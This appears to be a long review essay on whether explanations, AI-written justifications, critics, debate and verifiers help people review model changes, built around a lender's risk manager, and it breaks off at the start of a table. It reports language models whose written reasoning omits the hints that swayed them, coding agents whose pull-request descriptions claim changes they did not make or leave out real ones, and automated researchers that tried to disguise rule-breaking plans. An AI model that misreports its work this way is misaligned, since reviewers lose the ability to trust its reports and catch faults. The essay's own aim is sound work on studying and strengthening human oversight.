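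Reviewers can order tests, which is the best reason to think that the pooled results understate the value of explanations to them. In the adaptive version, the participants became more doubtful when the AI was unsure, but they still had to find the right answer with no new information. The risk manager can act on a doubt by asking for the payment records. So an explanation could help her even if it would not improve her decision by itself. But it has to raise more doubt about faulty changes than about sound ones, because if it makes her order extra tests for every proposal, she could just as well order them without it.

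The lack of feedback is the best reason to expect the opposite. Some participants learned the right answer within seconds, so they could see when the AI made mistakes, and they relied on it less afterward. If the risk manager approves the corrupted version in April, she won't see the extra defaults until much later, and by then she may have approved several more versions in the same way.

The effect of the reviewer's expertise is harder to assess. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts or to high-stakes decisions, neither of which they tested. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but they measured the benefit of combining people with AI, not the benefit of explanations. An experienced reviewer may still trust a persuasive explanation too much, as the data scientists did with their interpretability tools.

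The studies also provide little evidence about faults that are rare but serious. Participants in Bansal's experiment saw the AI fail on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the law questions. A reviewer who sees one faulty proposal a year may stop looking for faults, and an explanation that makes each proposal seem reasonable could make this worse. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that involving a person who lowers average accuracy can still be right if she prevents rare but very serious errors. That could justify keeping the risk manager, but not giving her an attribution difference unless it helps her catch those errors. The results for beer reviews and law questions suggest that it could make her more likely to miss them.

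The average effect of 0.09 is therefore a poor predictor of how an attribution difference would affect the risk manager's decisions. The finding that explanations can make people accept wrong advice more often matters more to her, because her worst mistake would be approving a faulty model. The next question is how the studies in which explanations helped differ from those in which they didn't.

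## When do explanations help, and why do they often fail?

Explanations have clearly helped people in a few experiments, mostly ones in which the answer was hard to find but easy to check. They did little in other experiments, and researchers think this may be because the explanations contained nothing new, people didn't read them closely, or people never learned whether they had decided correctly. Nearly all of this work concerns advice on single cases, so its reasoning applies better to the lender's risk manager than the effects it measured.

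### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI system claims that a maze has a way out but gives no explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws its route, the person can just check whether the line crosses a wall.

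Most explanations don't let a person confirm the system's answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. Highlighting what influenced an answer occasionally exposes an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that depends on a mark outside the lung. More often, the system makes a mistake for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who notices a bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch.

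Fok lists 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a lending task with attributions, people working with the AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, with or without explanations. Fok judged which explanations allowed checking after the results were public, so the results could have influenced those judgments. Four of the five tasks with checkable explanations involved answering questions and the fifth involved mazes, so none was much like predicting who will repay a loan.

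*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of the idea, five maze experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to find the real exit among four in each maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and it went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

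The line showing the suggested route reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues reason that a small maze takes so little work that the line saves hardly any. Writing the same route as a list ("left, up, right") was no better than giving a suggestion alone, since people had to trace the route through the maze. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

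In the large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If the system errs one time in five, always finding the right exit instead of always trusting the system earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the 50-cent rate, but only 0.2 cents more at the one-cent rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain.

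These were ideal conditions for an explanation, because every line accurately showed the system's route and any line that crossed a wall proved the route wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from SHAP attributions whether a prediction is right. The risk manager's incentives also differ from the participants'. If she approves a corrupted model, the lender loses the money, but she has to spend her own hours on extra checking.

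She cannot confirm that version B is a sound model, but she can check narrower claims, such as whether the model still responds to missed payments. Fok excludes model auditing and debugging from the argument and suggests that explanations may be better suited to those tasks than to single decisions.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation can be easy to check and still contain nothing that its reader doesn't already know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each outcome and always takes the action with the best expected result. For evidence *V*, the best attainable performance is:

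*R*(*V*) = average over *V* of [ highest expected *u*(*a*, *s*) given *V* ]

Here *s* is the true state, such as whether a proposed change is faulty, *a* is the action, and *u* is the score for taking that action in that state. Without evidence, the ideal decision-maker can only choose the action with the best average score. The evidence can be worth at most the difference between the ideal decision-maker's average scores with and without it.

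The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. In the earlier example of 90 sound proposals and 10 faulty ones, explanations raised the reviewer's accuracy from 86% to 89%. Suppose that approving a faulty version costs the lender 10 points and rejecting a sound one costs 1 point:

| | Sound versions rejected | Faulty versions approved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 10 | 100 |
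| Reject everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Reviewer without explanations | 9 | 5 | 59 |
| Reviewer with explanations | 2 | 9 | 92 |

With explanations, she now does worse than someone who rejects every proposal unread.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and its prediction:

*R*(inputs, prediction, explanation) = *R*(inputs, prediction)

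Software computes an explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so the explanation can't contain any information that they don't. It can therefore help only because people don't extract everything from the evidence in front of them. The risk manager can't compare two models' outputs for thousands of applicants in her head, so an attribution difference could be a useful summary. But she can't learn from it that the credit bureau changed its file format, because the inputs don't include that fact.

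Guo and colleagues estimate how much an explanation could help by starting with the decisions people make without one. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only those decisions as evidence, and subtract this from the best performance attainable with the inputs. A small difference means that people already use most of the available information. They then compare this difference with the behavioural value, which is how much people's actual performance changes when they receive the explanation.

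They applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI system raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error for random and genuine highlighting overlap. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, perhaps more careful reading.

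In the other experiment, by Bansal, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, and most of the explanations added almost no information that their decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that this result would have been predictable from a pilot with unaided people. That is plausible, but they made the argument after the results were known.

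Guo and colleagues also used a language model to simulate people judging whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, a task closer to reviewing a model. The evidence was a list of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised accuracy by only 2 points, and five features raised it by 4. The simulated readers left most of the information unused.

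Guo and colleagues reject Fok's claim that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. As a counterexample, they note that telling people how accurate the system is overall doesn't verify any particular answer, but can prompt them to rely more on their own knowledge. This seems right for the risk manager, because a chart that leads her to open the payment records is useful even though it doesn't prove anything.

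### Getting people to read the explanation

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of an AI system's competence and then stop examining its individual explanations. They tested three forms of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting advice. Some participants decided first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

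The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Its explanations gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each suggested replacement. The results for picking the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Explained advice, shown at once | Explained advice, with forcing |
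|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, these participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy was about the same as that of people who saw the advice immediately, so they must have done worse than that group when the AI was right. A lender might accept that trade-off if wrongful approvals cost it far more than wrongful rejections. The figures combine all three kinds of forcing, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they do not show the effect of deciding first alone.

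Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs a little less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a lender shouldn't choose a report format by asking reviewers which one they prefer. On the stricter test of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong, forcing significantly helped only people who reported enjoying demanding mental work.

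People who make their own decision first may still not read what they are shown afterwards. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The system was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Three of the four groups also saw feature attributions, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

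The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to pick the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. People would probably miss it less often in other cases, because this one was the easiest and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to read an explanation mainly when they have a reason to question their answer.

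When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but explanations didn't clearly improve this ability. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). The subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis, done after the failed attention test upset their original plans.

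Their results suggest that the risk manager may only glance at the attribution chart, because the corrupted version B passes its tests and she will probably expect to approve it before she sees the chart. The lender could adapt the idea of deciding first by asking her to write down which inputs she expects to matter more or less this month, given what she knows about the local economy. A sharp fall in the weight on missed payments would then contradict her prediction. Nobody has tested this with reviewers of model changes.

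### Learning from outcomes

People also need to learn when to trust a system, which is hard if they never find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only ten gave outcome feedback, telling participants the right answer after they had decided. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

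Like Vaccaro and colleagues, Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI against whichever of the two was better alone, so a positive *g* favours the combination:

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

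The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback. They also adjusted for each study characteristic that Vaccaro had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same.

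A more specific problem is that the estimate of 0.30 depends on 24 results from four studies, one of which is Bansal's. All of Bansal's participants received feedback, and even without explanations, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations therefore contributed little to at least some of the positive results for explanations with feedback.

Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback, and the risk manager's feedback is both delayed and noisy. When she rejects a version, she never learns how it would have performed unless the lender keeps running it in the background.

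Chance makes the outcomes harder to interpret. Fok imagines an AI system giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, a lender who follows the advice both times has relied on the system appropriately only once. Fok would instead ask whether the system was more likely than the person to be right, given what was known at the time. Similarly, a recession could raise defaults under a sound version B, and the risk manager would be wrong to blame her decision to approve it.

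### Three kinds of help for the lender's reviewer

The lender could give the risk manager an attribution chart alone, the chart plus test cases she can run through both versions of the model, or a record of how her earlier approvals turned out. No experiment has compared these options, but the research suggests what each could do.

| | Chart alone | Chart with test cases | Record of earlier approvals |
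|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | She has to find out for herself whether the shift is justified | She can quickly confirm how version B behaves | She can see whether similar changes caused trouble |
| Information | A summary of outputs that she couldn't read one by one | Answers to questions that she chooses | Outcomes that the models' inputs don't contain |
| Effort | Easy to skim if she already expects to approve | She has to pick a case, and can predict the result first | Easy to skim if most entries report no problems |
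| Learning | None | Immediate, but only about how the model behaves | Slow and affected by chance |

The test cases look like the most useful addition. The chart shows that missed payments count for less, but she could easily attribute that to a change in the economy. With test cases, she could do the earlier check herself by setting a past applicant's two missed payments to zero. If version A's estimated chance of default falls from 12% to 7% and version B's only from 8.1% to 8.0%, she would know within about a minute that missed payments barely affect version B's estimate for this applicant.

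She still wouldn't know whether missed payments should count for nothing in version B. A factory closure could explain why postcode matters more, but it is a poor explanation for why missed payments no longer matter, so she has a specific reason to open the payment file. If she finds that the software recorded blanks as zeros, version B is faulty, but a normal-looking file wouldn't rule out a fault somewhere else.

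Of the three, only the record of earlier approvals contains information from outside the two models and their data. If it shows that an input's weight has fallen this sharply twice before, both times because of a broken data feed, she should be suspicious of version B whatever its test results. But a lender that retrains monthly would need years to collect many such cases. Until then, the record might consist of eleven approvals with no known problems, which could lead her to think that checking is a waste of time.

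## Can reviewers rely on a justification written by an AI system?

A report with a chart, test cases and a history of past approvals takes time to assemble every month, so the lender may let a language model write it. Suppose the language model explains version B this way: "Missed payments now carry less weight because recent borrowers have mostly recovered from short-term arrears, while local conditions have become a better guide to default." This explanation fits every number in the chart, but it is wrong, because the weights actually changed when the lender's software misread blank entries in March.

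A justification written by an AI system can fail in two ways. It may not give the real reason for the change, and it may persuade the risk manager whether or not the change is good. Solving the first problem would not solve the second, because an honest argument for a bad change can still persuade her.

### Does the text give the real reason?

Retraining software produces version B only because it fits recent loans better. A language model that describes the change afterwards has to infer the cause from the data it receives, as an outside analyst would. But when a language model chose the change itself, for example by editing another agent's instructions, something in its input led to that choice, and researchers can check whether the model's account mentions that input.

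Most of these checks examine a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Turpin and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer to every example was (A). This and similar cues led the models to wrong answers, lowering their accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models almost never mentioned the cue and instead gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

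Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often this happens. Its researchers asked models the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They then looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer:

faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

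Across six kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A reviewer could learn something from a reason that appeared in these models' text, but very little from the absence of one.

Later work suggests that the acknowledgment rate depends heavily on the kind of influence. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If justification reports follow the same pattern, they would tend to omit the kind of influence that matters at the lender, because a data error that raises the test score looks helpful.

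The percentages also depend on how they are measured. Researchers usually use software to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that the result is sensitive to the choice of classifier, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. Reviewers may also see less than the researchers did, because they would normally receive only the finished report. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a divergence between models' reasoning and the answers that follow it.

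Exam questions with planted hints may make models look worse than they would on real work, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working it out. Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued in 2025 that the reasoning can still be highly informative, particularly on tasks too hard to do without it. Proposing a fix to a model is usually such a task. But nobody has measured how often justification reports give the real reasons for a proposed change.

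The lender could test individual reasons itself. Suppose an agent proposes allowing refunds of up to £50 and cites a rise in complaints about delays. Staff could remove those complaints from the input and run the agent again several times. If it keeps proposing the same change, the complaints were not necessary to its choice, and the report should not present them as the reason. This resembles a method that *Lie to Me* attributes to Lanham and colleagues, who shortened a model's reasoning, reworded it or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the model's answer changed.

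### Does a persuasive text improve decisions?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the second problem with 320 people recruited online. Half read a table of facts about a person and decided whether that person earned more than a certain income. The other half decided whether a student would pass a course. Everyone also saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, whose predictions were right about 70% of the time.

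For each task, one group of 40 saw only the prediction. Three more groups of 40 also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one. The explanations appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping them.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Each condition had 80 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.09, the average Haag found for other explanations, but a large benefit is unlikely.

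Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI. Marusich and colleagues found that only neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, although they had predicted that reliance would rise with persuasiveness. The increase was slightly smaller for persuasive explanations and smaller still for extreme ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Telling a model to write its reports in a neutral tone would therefore not prevent overreliance, and might encourage it.

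An exploratory analysis suggests why the extra reliance didn't raise accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. People who read the extremely persuasive version also took much longer to decide, and their times varied widely, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

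Describing attributions in prose may still help with understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Martens and colleagues in which people found a written account of SHAP attributions more convincing than the attributions alone in 93% of cases. Readers also understood the model's reasoning much better, but this didn't change whether they agreed with it. The risk manager might therefore grasp a difference in attributions more quickly from prose than from a chart, but be no better at judging version B.

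All the explanations in the main experiment argued for the model's actual prediction, but deliberately deceptive ones could be more effective. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This matters for automated proposals because a few of Chen's automated researchers tried to disguise plans that broke the rules.

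### Descriptions written by coding agents

Software developers already do a job much like the risk manager's. A coding agent changes some code and submits the change as a pull request, with a description of what it did and why. A developer then decides whether to merge the change into the main code. The main difference is that a developer can read the change itself, whereas nobody can read version B's weights.

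Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked whether 23,247 descriptions by five agents matched the code. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × length match + 0.4 × file match + 0.3 × task match

The score's three parts measure whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. Only 406 descriptions (1.7%) scored below the cut-off of 0.61. This probably undercounts the mismatches, because the score found only 55% of the clear ones in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

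They also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions. In 45% of them the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes. Omissions are more dangerous for reviewers, who can check for a claimed change, but the description gives them no reason to look for one it leaves out.

People accepted 28% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80% of the others. This is weak evidence that reviewers notice false descriptions and reject them, because 234 of the 406 mismatches came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and people accepted only 3.4% of those. Many of them may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. The score Gong and colleagues use also compares the description only with the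 code, so it doesn't measure whether a stated reason is true.

The style of a description seems to matter less than merge rates alone would suggest. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI Codex was the only one of five agents to use headings and lists frequently, and that it had the highest merge rate, 82.6%, compared with 43.0% for Copilot. However, the median Codex pull request was merged or closed in just over a minute (0.02 hours). Few people could have read the description and checked the code in that time, so the headings can't explain much of the difference. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code might explain it.

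Familiarity with the agent is a stronger predictor of acceptance. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), projects new to an agent accepted 37% of its performance fixes, while those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. Reviewers may trust the agent because its earlier work was good, or these projects may accept most pull requests from agents.

None of these studies measured whether a description makes reviewers miss defects. The nearest evidence comes from *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment in which 385 people accepted or rejected a proposed revision that was either correct or incorrect. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study with planted faults,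 reviewers spent more time on code labelled as AI-written but did not scrutinise it more closely. A note at the top of the report saying that an AI system wrote it would therefore do little to protect against missed defects.

Developers say that they are more careful than this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one. More than half said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would give them enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, about twice the share who said so for human-written changes. These are self-reports, and reviewers may behave differently when they have many changes waiting.

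### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers did under that kind of pressure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

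| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Not all of that increase was due to AI, and the main estimate is that using AI was associated with a 1.46-fold increase. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more of them without comment.

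Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had caught few serious defects, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones, or defects got through and nobody has noticed them yet.

He and colleagues can't tell which, and claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate depends on the reviewers whose checks became less thorough, so it can't measure what they missed. Developers reverse a change only after they discover a problem, so the reversal rate misses undiscovered problems. The corrupted version B would look like a success by both measures, since the risk manager approved it and nobody has withdrawn it. The study does show that human review can shrink considerably without any sign of a problem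 in the figures managers usually watch.

It is less clear that people neglect AI-written changes in particular. At this company, AI-written pull requests were as likely as comparable ones to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But in projects with both agent and human pull requests, the paper's figures imply that people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human ones.

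*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for their AI-written pull requests than for the rest, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted results by contributor. The total number of proposals may therefore matter more than who wrote them. The lender's risk manager could read one report a month carefully, but probably not one a day.

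### A second model as critic

If one model writes the case for version B, the lender could ask another to look for faults in it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this kind of help with 29 professional developers, who reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. The developers agreed with most of the problems the AI review raised. They found more minor problems with its help, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. They also concentrated on the code that the AI review mentioned and searched less elsewhere.

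This result is discouraging for the lender because a critic that objected to the wording of version B's report or the size of its test sample could draw attention away from the payment records. The experiment used a model from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much better at finding faults in code. But even with a better critic, people might still check only what it points out.

AI review tools also create work for people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, a significantly lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches based on their own comments, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The delay disappeared when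 the software collapsed the patches by default.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that relying too much on AI was making reviews shallower. They suggested ways to deal with the other severe problems AI had brought to their reviews, but not with this one.

### Two models on opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about short stories that the models could read and the human judges could not. The models could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88%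 of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

This is a far larger gain than any explanation produced in the pooled experiments, but the debaters had a great advantage over the judge because only they had read the story. In a follow-up, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges. Debate improved on the judges' unaided answers when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, and gave mixed results when they did not. The lack of such an information gap may also explain why Bansal's participants, who had already read the whole review or law question, did no better when the explanation included the case for a second answer.

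A debate would be most promising for the lender if both models could search material that the risk manager has no time to read, such as the raw payment files from January to April. The model arguing against version B could then quote a February record with "2" entered for missed payments and an April record with that field blank, and software could confirm that both quotations were genuine. If both models saw only the attribution chart and the test results, they would probably argue about the local economy, and the risk manager might still approve the corrupted version.

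No one has tested either a critic or a debate with people who approve model changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies of which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written pull requests, including recorded reasons for a change and one AI system's review of another's work. Until someone runs those studies, the lender should treat an AI-written objection as a suggestion about where to look, and should not take a lack of objections as evidence that version B is sound.

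## What should the report contain, and how can its usefulness be tested?

A risk manager who receives a steady stream of reports may start to read them less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of code changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the share of reviews in which they asked for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents may have improved over that time, and the rise in approvals is smaller (from 30.5% to 36.6%) when each reviewer is weighted equally. The result is still a reason to keep full reports for the changes that need them.

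### Which changes need a full report?

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. Before a system goes into use, its provider chooses a list of measurements, such as accuracy and stability, and an acceptable range for them. An update that leaves this range requires reassessment, a rollback or some other strong response. For updates that stay within it, software compares the new measurements with those from the original deployment:

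tell users if Δ(*m*₀, *m*ₜ) > ε

Here *m*₀ and *m*ₜ are the measurements at deployment and after the update, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Like Lonkar's test, this test uses a fixed reference, so it also catches small changes that accumulate.

Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a hospital system that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. After eight months, a firmware upgrade alters the images from the hospital's CT scanners, so the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its advice on borderline cases flips more often. Doctors who learned the old pattern have no time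 to read technical documents during an emergency. Ferrario and Hatherley would show them a short banner about patients over 75, with a link to a summary of which recommendations changed and in which direction, and would give auditors a full log.

The provider would also record that the hospital had received the notice. Suppose a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the update.

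The threshold only works if someone has chosen the right measurements. Suppose the lender tracks the share of defaulters that its model would decline, which rises from 0.48 to 0.54, and the overall approval rate, which rises from 0.70 to 0.71. These changes add up to a distance of 0.07, below a threshold of 0.10, so version B gets no full report. If the lender also tracks approvals among applicants who had two or more missed payments before March, that rate rises from 0.22 to 0.61 and the distance becomes 0.46. But with too many measurements, small chance changes can exceed the threshold, since 40 changes of 0.005 would add up to 0.20. The lender could set its threshold by measuring how far harmless retrainings move the distance. Ferrario and Hatherley leave these choices to each provider and have not tested whether such notices improve decisions.

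### Changes that need no human approval

Some changes may not need a human reviewer. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) sets two conditions for letting software change an AI agent unattended. The operator must have kept the old version, so that restoring it doesn't require another approval. The operator must also have measured the strength of the verifier, the program or language model that approves changes. The paper defines strength as the verifier's correlation with a trusted reference, from −1 to 1. A verifier that approves everything scores 0, even if most of the changes it sees are good.

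If either condition fails or nobody has measured it, the software makes no decision. It records this separately from a rejection, along with the missing condition, so that a person can see what is waiting and why. The risk manager's form should also let her postpone a decision. Otherwise, if she needs the payment file before she can decide, she will still have to record an approval or a rejection.

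Wang and Qi found a weak verifier on their own company's platform. A language model scored the variety of training sets and was instructed to mark down sets dominated by a few tasks. In the setting the company used, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. The score stayed the same after the researchers deleted every mention of imbalance from the model's input. The lender can easily run a similar test if a language model checks its reports. Staff can delete everything about missed payments from a report and see whether the verdict changes.

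The researchers also tested rollback on an airline customer-service benchmark. When they restored a saved copy of the agent's instructions, the agent behaved as it originally had, apart from normal variation between runs. When they had software write an undo without seeing the old instructions, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than chance variation would explain. Even a perfect rollback cannot change the outcomes of tasks completed before it. While three approved changes were in use, they altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Almost as many tasks went from failure to success (18) as the reverse (20), so the average success rate reflected little of the effect.

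The evidence for keeping old versions is stronger than the evidence for any particular verifier standard. Weaker verifiers appeared to choose worse changes, but the result was not statistically significant, and Wang and Qi give no universal minimum strength. They tested only edits to instructions. Their platform still requires human approval for changes to weights, because the verifier for those changes is a language model of the kind that failed silently.

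A measurement of a verifier's strength can also go out of date. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that the errors of language models judging code fixes depended on which agent had written the fix. The agents' own accounts of their work did not seem to be the cause. Showing the judges the message that belonged to the fix, instead of an unrelated one, changed how often they wrongly accepted fixes by between −1.2 and +0.7 percentage points, depending on the judge, and none of these changes was significant. The lender should therefore measure its verifier again when it replaces the verifier or the software that proposes changes.

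The lender's retraining meets the rollback condition because the lender keeps version A. But its tests passed a model trained on corrupted records, so they are too weak to justify approving version B on their own.

### Ten entries and the decisions they serve

A full report should help the risk manager make specific decisions. The table lists ten entries and the kind of evidence behind each. The label "Software" means that experiments show the information matters for judging a change, but not that reviewers use it well.

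| Entry | Decision it serves | Basis |
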